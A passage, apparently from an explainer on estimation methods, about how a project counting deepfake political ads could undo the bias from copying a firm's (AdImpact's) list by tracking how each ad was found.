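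The project could undo some of the copying if it had recorded how it found each ad. In the example with 400 ads, removing the 60 it knew about only from the firm would restore the list of 160, the overlap of 40 and the correct estimate. With AdImpact, the project would have to remove every ad it had listed solely because of an AdImpact report and keep those its coders or its disclaimer search had found independently. The estimate would probably still be too low, because both organisations would tend to notice the same obvious deepfakes, but it would no longer necessarily equal the number of ads on the project's own list.
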